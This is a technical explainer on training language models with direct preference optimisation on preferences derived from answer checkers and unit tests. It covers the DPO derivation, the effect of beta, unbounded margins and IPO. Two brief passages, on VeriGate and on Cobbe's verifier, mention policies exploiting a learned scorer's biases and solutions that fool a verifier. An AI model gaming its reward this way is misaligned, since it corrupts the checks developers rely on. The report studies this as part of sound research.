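# Direct preference optimisation with verifier-derived preferences, and what weighting the examples changes

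## What is a verifier-derived preference?

A verifier-derived preference is a label that marks one response as better than another based on scores from a verifier, which is any procedure that scores a response for correctness. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference labels. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method for comparisons made by people, on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. On a mathematics problem or a programming task, a program can often replace the human labeller. It compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the code against tests, and the response that passes becomes the preferred one.

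### Policies, references and the older pipeline

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler draws one. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response $y$:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) treats the language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes tiny, so the field works with logarithms. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so long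 responses have low log-probabilities even when they are good. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-probability of about −10.5, so the model would write it about once in 38,000 tries.

The simplest way to change a policy is supervised fine-tuning: collect good responses and adjust the model's parameters to raise their log-probability, token by token. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with preference training, which works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. The fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy against which one measures every later change. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

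$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

the average, over responses that the new policy produces, of how much more likely the new policy makes them than the old one did. It is zero when the two agree. If the reference splits evenly between two answers and the new policy splits 90 to 10, it is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37.

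Before DPO, developers who had comparisons mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov and colleagues describe in three phases. The first is supervised fine-tuning. In the second, people compare pairs of sampled responses, and the developers fit a reward model, a separate network that maps a prompt and a response to a number $r(x,y)$. The fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

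$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. In the third phase a reinforcement-learning algorithm draws fresh responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

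The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference. The penalty is useful because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. DPO optimises the same objective with a single classification loss on the pairs, so it needs no separate reward model or sampling loop.

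### What verifiers check

The simplest verifier is an answer matcher, which extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a stored one. Two datasets of problems with stored answers recur throughout the literature. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, which has 8,500 grade-school word problems (7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing) that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 harder problems (7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing) from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty.

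Models have improved quickly on both GSM8K and MATH. The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tried solved 6.9% of MATH, and they extrapolated that reaching 40% would take about $10^{35}$ parameters. Three years later, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reported 51.7% on MATH and 88.2% on GSM8K with 7 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, scored 93.5% on GSM8K both before and after its last training stage, a level that the paper calls close to saturation. Newer tests are harder, such as the 30,676 Olympiad-level problems of *MathNet* (2026), on which Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 78.4%. GSM8K and MATH are still useful for comparing two training methods on the same modest starting model, but they are a poor measure of what the strongest systems can do.

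Even matching an answer takes some care. MATH solutions put the final answer in a marked box, and the grading rules of Hendrycks and colleagues count 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, ignore spaces, let a response omit units and allow the factors of a polynomial in any order. For GSM8K, the checker in *Tulu 3* takes the last number in the response. Neither procedure checks the reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed steps.

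For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The tests miss errors that appear only on other inputs, and they miss ugly or slow code unless a test measures it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar checkers for other domains, including database lookup for factual questions, the final result of a game, and proof assistants such as Lean for formal mathematics. Unusually for a verifier, a proof assistant checks every inference, but it cannot check whether the formal statement captures the intended problem.

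All of these except the proof assistant are outcome verifiers, which judge only the final result. A process verifier scores the intermediate steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label each step of model-written MATH solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a model to predict the labels. Its score for a solution is the probability that every step is correct, computed as the product of the step probabilities. Ten steps at 0.95 each therefore give about 0.60, and a long sound solution can score below a short one. On a wrong solution, an outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while step labels locate it. When the researchers used the scorer to choose among many sampled solutions, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 MATH test problems, ahead of both a trained outcome scorer and majority voting. (They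 had moved the other 4,500 test problems into training. The remaining 500 have become a common benchmark under the name MATH-500.)

Human step labels are expensive, so later work often estimates them. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025), for example, samples eight continuations from each intermediate step and derives the step's label from how they end. The label then measures whether the model can still reach the right answer from that step, not whether the step is valid. These can differ because a strong model may recover from a bad step and a weak one may fail after a good one. The scorer is also a learned model, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on its scores can exploit its biases without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tries to avoid this by checking steps with ordinary code generated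 from each operation's declared input and output types. These checks need no labels, but they cover only properties that the types express.

A language model can also act as the judge. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains judges in three formats: one gives a yes or no on the final answer, another gives a verdict on each step and then an overall verdict, and the last writes a rationale before each step verdict. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a judge that must rule only on the final answer can still work through the steps in its own reasoning first, which blurs the line between outcome and process. A judge needs no stored answer and can respond to anything in the text, including a gap in an argument that an answer matcher would miss. But its verdict is a prediction, so it can be wrong. In early work, Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier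 to rank candidate solutions. Accuracy rose as they gave it more candidates, up to 400, and then began to fall, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier.

Composite scorers add several signals, such as correctness and a reward model's estimate of quality. The sum can rank two correct responses, which a pass-or-fail check cannot do, but it does not show which signal produced the difference. In reinforcement learning experiments on GSM8K, *Tulu 3* compared such a sum with the answer check alone. The answer check alone gave better scores, and adding the reward model made the results noisier.

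### From samples to pairs

The standard recipe for turning verdicts into preferences is short, and Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, give a clear version of it:

1. Sample $n$ responses to a prompt from the current model.
2. Score each one 1 or 0 with the verifier.
3. Split them into an accepted and a rejected set.
4. Pair members of the accepted set (the "chosen" responses) with members of the rejected set, and skip the prompt if either set is empty.

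In a GSM8K problem that Cobbe and colleagues print, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? The answer is 6. Suppose a model produces the following eight responses (invented here) and the verifier takes the last number in each as the answer.

| Sample | Working | Last number | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | accepted |
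| 2 | 2 dozen is 24; 4 × 24 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | accepted |
| 3 | 4 × 2 = 8; 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 | 0.5 | rejected |
| 4 | 4 × 12 = 48; 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | 3 | rejected |
| 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | accepted |
| 6 | 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 98; 98 ÷ 16 = 6.125 | 6.125 | rejected |
| 7 | 8 dozen; 8 × 10 = 80; 80 ÷ 16 = 5 | 5 | rejected |
| 8 | 4 × 24 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6, so each person eats 6 of the 96 | 96 | rejected |

The verifier accepts three of the eight responses, so the solve rate $p$, the share of sampled responses that pass, is 3/8. Three accepted and five rejected responses allow 15 pairs. Pang and colleagues pair the accepted and rejected responses in order, returning to the start of either list when it runs out. For five pairs, this gives response 1 preferred over response 3, 2 over 4, 5 over 6, 1 over 7 and 2 over 8.

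Three of these pairs are what one would want. In the pair that prefers sample 5 to sample 6, the chosen response adds two unrelated numbers and happens to get the correct answer, 6, while the rejected one sets up the problem correctly but makes one multiplication error. Sample 6 is a hard negative, a wrong response close to a correct one. In the pair that prefers sample 2 to sample 8, both solutions are sound, and sample 8 is rejected because of how it ends. Eight real samples would usually produce fewer problems than this example, but both faults follow directly from checking only the last number.

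A prompt yields no preference pair if all its responses pass or all fail. For $n$ independent samples and a solve rate of $p$, this happens with probability $p^n+(1-p)^n$. With eight samples, that is under 1% at a solve rate of 0.5 and about 66% at 0.95 (or, by symmetry, 0.05). With thirty samples, the 66% falls to about 21%. The recipe therefore concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty for the current model, and the set of such problems changes as the model improves.

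Pang and colleagues worked around this on GSM8K. They drew 30 responses per problem, added the human-written solution to the accepted set so that it was never empty, and built 10 pairs. This let them use problems the model always fails, but it mixed off-policy data (text from another source) into on-policy data (the model's own samples). They also raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 in the last two of their four rounds, hoping that the improved model would still make enough mistakes to form pairs. Each round produced about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. Their training counts as iterative because they regenerated the pairs every round, whereas offline training uses one fixed set throughout and online training regenerates pairs continually.

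The number of pairs per prompt implicitly weights the prompts. If $k$ of $n$ responses are accepted, there are $k(n-k)$ possible pairs, so a prompt with eight responses gives 16 pairs if four pass and 7 if only one does. Training on all of them uses the first prompt more than twice as often as the second, even without explicit weights. Using a fixed number of pairs per prompt removes that difference.

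### What changes when a verifier replaces a person

The most obvious change is that labelling takes less human work. Lightman and colleagues needed people to supply 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions. An answer matcher needs only one stored answer per problem and can then label any number of responses. With 30 samples for each of 7,500 problems, that is 225,000 labels per round. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, adds that programmatic checks remove the subjectivity of human labels. This is true of answer matching and most unit tests, which return the same verdict on the same response every time, but less true of a model judge. A repeatable verdict can also be wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, stress that automated verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some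 wrong ones.

Using a verifier also changes what the preference label means. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and of qualities that are hard to quantify. A correctness check ignores these, so a terse right answer beats a carefully explained, well-organised wrong one, and two right answers tie even if one is badly written. The label also no longer reflects the strength of the preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often people disagree about a pair indicates how far apart the two responses are. With a deterministic verifier, the accepted response always wins, whether the rejected one was nearly right or gibberish. Much of the interest in weighting pairs comes from wanting to recover some of that information.

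Besides DPO, a verifier's verdicts can be used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* introduced. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with the verifier. The policy generates new responses throughout training and receives a fixed reward for each one that passes (10 points in *Tulu 3*) and zero for each one that fails, with a KL penalty subtracted in both cases.

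Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is a widely used algorithm for this. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It therefore doesn't need the extra network that older algorithms train to estimate expected reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, each accepted response among Beth's eight would score about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. A group that all passed or all failed would provide no training signal about correctness, just as it yields no pairs for DPO.

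## How does DPO turn preference pairs into a policy?

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO's loss by solving the RLHF objective algebraically. The solution links every reward function to one optimal policy, so a single step both fits a reward model to the preference pairs and trains the policy.

### From the objective to the loss

Fix a prompt $x$ and let $r$ be any reward function. For that prompt, the RLHF objective is

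$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The policy that maximises it has a closed form. Multiply the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

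The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is the partition function. To check that $\pi^*$ really is the maximum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Substituting this into $J$ makes the reference policy cancel and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximum. For example, if $\beta=0.5$ and one response earns one more unit of reward than another, the ratio of their probabilities under $\pi^*$ is $e^2\approx 7.4$ times their ratio under the reference.

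Nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ responses of just 20 tokens. DPO avoids the sum by working only with differences in reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a chosen response $y^+$ beats a rejected response $y^-$ depends on $r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)$. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, since it depends only on the prompt, and so it cancels:

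$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

What remains is ordinary maximum likelihood. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, and choose the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed preferences most probable. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward of a response, and the margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss is then

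$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

DPO needs only four log-probabilities for each pair. Two come from the frozen reference model, so a developer can compute them once before training, which Lambert recommends to save memory.

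The implicit reward leaves out $\beta\log Z(x)$, but Rafailov and colleagues prove that this loses no generality. Two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, and exactly one member of each family of such rewards has the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Implicit rewards can therefore be compared between responses to the same prompt but not across prompts.

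### What the derivation assumes

The algebra requires $\beta>0$ and a reference policy that gives every response nonzero probability. Language models meet the second condition because their output layer never gives a token zero probability.

The DPO derivation also treats the probability of each response as freely adjustable. A real network shares its parameters across all responses, so a training step that lowers the probability of one wrong solution also changes the probabilities of similar solutions, including correct ones.

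Of DPO's assumptions, the Bradley–Terry model has drawn the most attention. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that this assumption is stronger than necessary. DPO and RLHF share the same optimal policy even if the preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry, as long as both fit the same Bradley–Terry loss and that loss has a minimum. The loss has no minimum when the best fit sends some reward to infinity, as happens with verifier labels.

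The pairs have to cover the responses that the policy might produce. If there are three possible responses and the pairs involve only two, the loss fixes the ratio between those two but lets the third take any share of the probability, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show for a closely related loss. Rafailov and colleagues deal with part of this problem by starting from the model that generated the pairs. When they don't have that model, they first fine-tune another model on the chosen responses, so that the reference model is closer to the data.

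### The gradient, and one pair worked through

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference terms in $m$ are constants, so they vanish when one differentiates with respect to $\theta$. For a single pair this gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big].$$

The bracket is a direction in parameter space that raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the step. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order by a wide margin, exactly 0.5 when they are equal, and close to 0 when the pair is clearly in the right order. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong, even if the developer supplies no pair weights.

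Take a pair with $\beta=0.1$. Under the reference, the chosen response has a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −55. Training starts from the reference, so every margin is 0 at the first step. After some training, the chosen response is at −58 and the rejected one at −59, and

$$m=0.1\times\big[(-58+60)-(-59+55)\big]=0.1\times 6=0.6.$$

| | First step | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | −60 | −58 |
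| Log-probability of the rejected response | −55 | −59 |
| Margin $m$ | 0 | 0.6 |
| Loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$ | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gradient factor, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ | 0.1 × 0.50 | 0.1 × 0.35 |

The probability ratio between the two responses has changed by a factor of $e^6\approx 400$, but the gradient factor has fallen by less than a third. With $\beta$ this small, DPO keeps widening the gap between the responses long after they are in the right order.

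In this example the policy also becomes more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one, but the loss doesn't require that. If training had reached log-probabilities of −59 for the chosen response and −57 for the rejected one, the margin would be 0.3 and the loss would have fallen to 0.55, but the policy would still be about seven times as likely to write the rejected response. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes DPO as a smoothed ranking loss whose target is the reference policy's gap between the two responses. If the reference favours the wrong response, the target is negative, and the policy can have a low loss while still ranking the pair wrongly.

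Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without the factor $\sigma(-m)$. Their evidence comes from a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this factor. When given forum posts to summarise, the resulting model mostly repeated the word "when". They show two of these samples but give no measurements, and they exclude the baseline from their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was generally meaningless. The failure is unsurprising because the reference policy enters the gradient only through $\sigma(-m)$, so removing the factor also removes the reference from training, except as a starting point. The rejected response then receives the same downward push however unlikely it already is.

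### What beta controls

The effect of $\beta$ on the ideal policy is easiest to see when people disagree about a pair. If a share $\gamma$ of them prefer $y^+$, the loss is smallest where $\sigma(m)=\gamma$, which means

$$m=\log\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},\qquad \frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

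The ideal margin depends only on the level of agreement, and $\beta$ determines how much that margin changes the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. With 80% agreement, the margin is about 1.39, which changes the ratio by a factor of 16 at $\beta=0.5$ and about a million at $\beta=0.1$. At 50% agreement, the margin is 0 and the ratio should stay the same as in the reference. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, added pairs of nearly equal quality to translation and summarisation data and used this formula to explain the results. The trained policies stayed closer to the reference, as the formula predicts, and performed worse on the task. The standard recipe for verifier-derived pairs does not produce such ties.

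Lambert argues that $\beta$ fixes the KL distance from the reference because DPO steps towards the exact solution that $\beta$ defines. This is fair for the optimum, but training may stop well before reaching it. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. At the first step, the derivative with respect to the log-ratio $m/\beta$ has size $\beta/2$, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference but also slows that movement.

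Kruzhilov tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the preference dataset HelpSteer3, with four values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.01 and five random seeds for each. The first gradients were proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2%. At the smallest value the policy barely left the reference. The final KL divergence was 0.83 per token at $\beta=0.002$ but only 0.54 at $\beta=0.01$, so the largest departure came at an intermediate value. Kruzhilov explains the pattern by supposing that training on a pair effectively stops once the gradient falls below some tolerance $\tau$. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-m)=\tau$ gives a final margin of

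$$m=\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)\quad\text{for }\beta>2\tau.$$

For $\beta\le 2\tau$ the policy stays at its starting point. Above that, the departure in log-probability, $m/\beta$, rises to a maximum at about $\beta=4.6\,\tau$ and then declines. The fitted tolerance $\tau$ was about 0.0006, so the common setting of $\beta=0.1$ is far above the peak, in the range where a smaller $\beta$ produces a larger departure. The runs used plain gradient descent. Kruzhilov notes that adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each step, partly hide the effect.

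The dual role of $\beta$ also makes loss curves hard to compare between runs that use different values of it. A loss of 0.44 always corresponds to a margin of 0.6, but that margin is a change of 6 in the log-ratio between the responses at $\beta=0.1$ and a change of 60 at $\beta=0.01$.

### What the original experiments covered

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three kinds of text generation with models of up to 6 billion parameters. By default they used $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but for summarisation they used $\beta=0.5$. They compared DPO mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF at the time.

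In the sentiment task, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier ranked four continuations of each of 25,000 openings, which gave six pairs per opening. The classifier also served as the true reward, which made it possible to plot reward against KL divergence over 22 training runs with different methods and settings. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier.

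The summarisation experiment trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. In a separate test, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. The dialogue experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 170,000 conversations. There DPO matched or beat sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, a method that takes far more computation.

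None of these tasks involved mathematics, code or any other problem with a checkable answer. The sentiment task comes closest to the verifier setting because a program supplied the labels and would always give the same text the same label. But tone depends on the whole text and varies by degrees, whereas one wrong digit can turn an accepted solution into a rejected one. The results show that DPO can optimise its objective efficiently on small models, but not whether it improves reasoning.

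### What happens when the labels never disagree

Suppose the reward is simply the verifier's verdict, 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. The closed-form optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted response by $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to every rejected one. The two implicit rewards are $1-\beta\log Z(x)$ and $-\beta\log Z(x)$, so the margin between any accepted and any rejected response is exactly 1, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference has a solve rate of $p$, the optimal policy has a solve rate of

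$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

With Beth's solve rate of 3/8, the probability of an accepted response is 62% at $\beta=1$, 82% at $\beta=0.5$ and 99.99% at $\beta=0.1$. The accepted responses keep their relative proportions, so the policy doesn't collapse onto a single way of solving the problem.

DPO trained on the same verdicts has no such finite optimum. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward margin of 1 means that the better response wins 73% of the time. A deterministic verifier picks the accepted response 100% of the time, which corresponds to $\gamma=1$ and an infinite margin. The optimum for the 0/1 reward has a margin of 1, but DPO's gradient factor there is still $0.27\,\beta$, so training keeps increasing the margin. DPO would have the same optimum as the 0/1 reward if the labels were sampled so that the accepted response won only 73% of the time, so the mismatch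 comes from the labels having no noise.

The same thing happens with many pairs. A deterministic verifier never accepts a response in one pair and rejects it in another, so adding a constant $c$ to the implicit reward of every accepted response and subtracting it from every rejected one raises every margin by $2c$. (Any shift needed to keep the probabilities summing to one applies to both sides and cancels.) The loss keeps falling towards zero as $c$ grows, but never reaches it. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a version of this for a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair. For any $\beta>0$, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, relative to the same ratio under the reference, goes to infinity. They conclude that $\beta$ can affect how fast the policy reaches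 the degenerate solution but not which solution it reaches.

Real networks have no separate parameter for each response, but theoretical work suggests that large enough networks behave similarly to a model that does. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) approximates the margins as linear functions of the parameters near the starting point. DPO then becomes logistic regression, the standard linear method for two-way classification. If some direction in parameter space raises every margin, the parameters keep moving away from the starting point, and their direction converges to the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given distance moved. In this approximation, $\beta$ scales every pair's features equally, so it does not affect the limiting direction.

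Whether the divergence is harmful depends on what one wants from the policy. *Mind the Gap* (2026) treats it as reassuring. With a finite set of consistent labels, a flexible enough model can make every margin arbitrarily large, so driving the loss to zero guarantees that the model ranks every training pair correctly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues treat the divergence as overfitting, and their main example is a pair that 80% of people would order the same way. If the dataset contains only a few comparisons of that pair, they may all agree by chance, and DPO will then move the losing response towards zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$.

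That example carries over only partly to verifiers. A verifier consistently rejects a wrong answer because it is wrong, not because of chance in sampling, and the right probability for that answer may be zero. But the verdict may be mistaken, as it was for sample 8 of Beth's problem, where the working was sound, and an unbounded push against a good solution is worse than a bounded one. An infinite margin also does not require accepted solutions to become more likely. Fisch and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a policy minimises the DPO loss if it moves all probability off the rejected responses and leaves each chosen one with any amount above zero. The remaining probability can go to text that appears nowhere in the data, which matters for likelihood displacement, the fall in the probability of chosen responses during DPO.

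RLHF has the same infinite optimum in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is less affected in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite and so lets the KL penalty still constrain the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise says that DPO loses an important source of regularisation when it drops the reward model. A 0/1 verifier that scores responses directly, as in RLVR, avoids the problem because its reward cannot exceed 1.

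### Identity preference optimisation

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute the infinite margin to the choice of objective. When Bradley–Terry holds, RLHF and DPO maximise the log-odds of winning, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability that a response beats another one. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising $q$ from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds about 2.3. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the average of $q$ and subtracts the same KL penalty. Since $q$ cannot exceed 1, the penalty still constrains the policy when the labels are unanimous.

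The optimal policy again has a closed form. It is proportional to the reference probability times $e^{g(y)/\beta}$, where $g(y)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats a response from the sampling model. (The paper writes $\tau$ where this report writes $\beta$.) For a perfect verifier, $g$ follows from the sampling model's solve rate $p$ if ties count as half a win. An accepted response beats the fraction $1-p$ of responses that fail and ties with the fraction $p$ that pass, so $g=1-p/2$. A rejected response only ties with the other failures, so $g=(1-p)/2$. IPO's ideal margin is the difference between these two values, which is ½ for every solve rate. Its ideal policy is therefore the one that the 0/1 reward would give with $\beta$ doubled.

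For training on pairs, the authors derive a squared loss. Up to a constant factor, and in the notation used here, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{m}{\beta}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

The IPO loss for each pair is lowest at $m=\tfrac12$, and its gradient changes sign there. The worked pair has $m=0.6$, so IPO would lower $m$ slightly, while DPO would raise it further. The table below compares the optimal policies when the reference policy gives equal probability to one correct and one wrong answer.

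| Objective | Margin at the optimum | Probability of the correct answer, β = 1 | Probability of the correct answer, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised 0/1 reward | 1 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| IPO | ½ | 0.62 | 0.993 |
| DPO | none (grows without limit) | tends to 1 | tends to 1 |

At $\beta=0.1$ the three are nearly indistinguishable in this tiny example. The target matters more when $\beta$ is large or when the reference strongly favours the wrong response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) highlights the second case. IPO targets a fixed improvement over the reference, which may be too small to reverse the reference's ranking. In the worked pair, the rejected response's log-probability under the reference is 5 higher than the chosen one's. IPO's target at $\beta=0.1$ is exactly 5, which leaves the two responses equally likely. At $\beta=0.2$ the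 target is 2.5, and the rejected response stays about 12 times as likely as the chosen one even when the IPO loss is zero.

A finite margin also does not prevent the probabilities of both responses from falling together. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO, like DPO, keeps the ratio of the two probabilities near the reference ratio but does not keep either probability near its own reference value.

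The experiments in the IPO paper are very small. One of them ranked three possible actions and trained a three-parameter policy on the three resulting pairs, for 18,000 steps and with ten random seeds. DPO converged to always choosing the top action at every value of the penalty, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as the penalty grew. This confirms the algebra, but the experiment involves no language model, and the paper leaves testing on one to future work.

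Fisch and colleagues propose another finite target. They train the policy, again with a squared loss, so that the margin matches the difference between the scores an explicit reward model gives the two responses. They prove that with sufficiently diverse data this has the same solution as the RLHF objective. In their experiments, which used learned reward models and human preference data, the method did about as well as DPO when the data were unbiased and better when they were biased. With a 0/1 verifier in place of the reward model, the target would be 1 for an accepted response paired with a rejected one and 0 for two responses with the same verdict, so the method could also learn from ties, which the standard recipe discards.

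### Stopping early

Most developers who use DPO don't change the loss. They stop training after a limited number of steps, which keeps the margins finite in a different way. Consider a single pair and suppose that the bracketed direction in its gradient stays fixed. Under small gradient steps the margin then grows at a rate proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, and solving the equation shows that the time needed to reach a margin of $m$ is proportional to

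$$e^m+m-1.$$

Reaching a margin of 6 takes about 18 times as long as reaching 3, so any ordinary run stops far short of the infinite optimum. With Kruzhilov's fitted tolerance, the margin at $\beta=0.1$ would stall at about 5, although that figure depends on the optimiser and the length of training.

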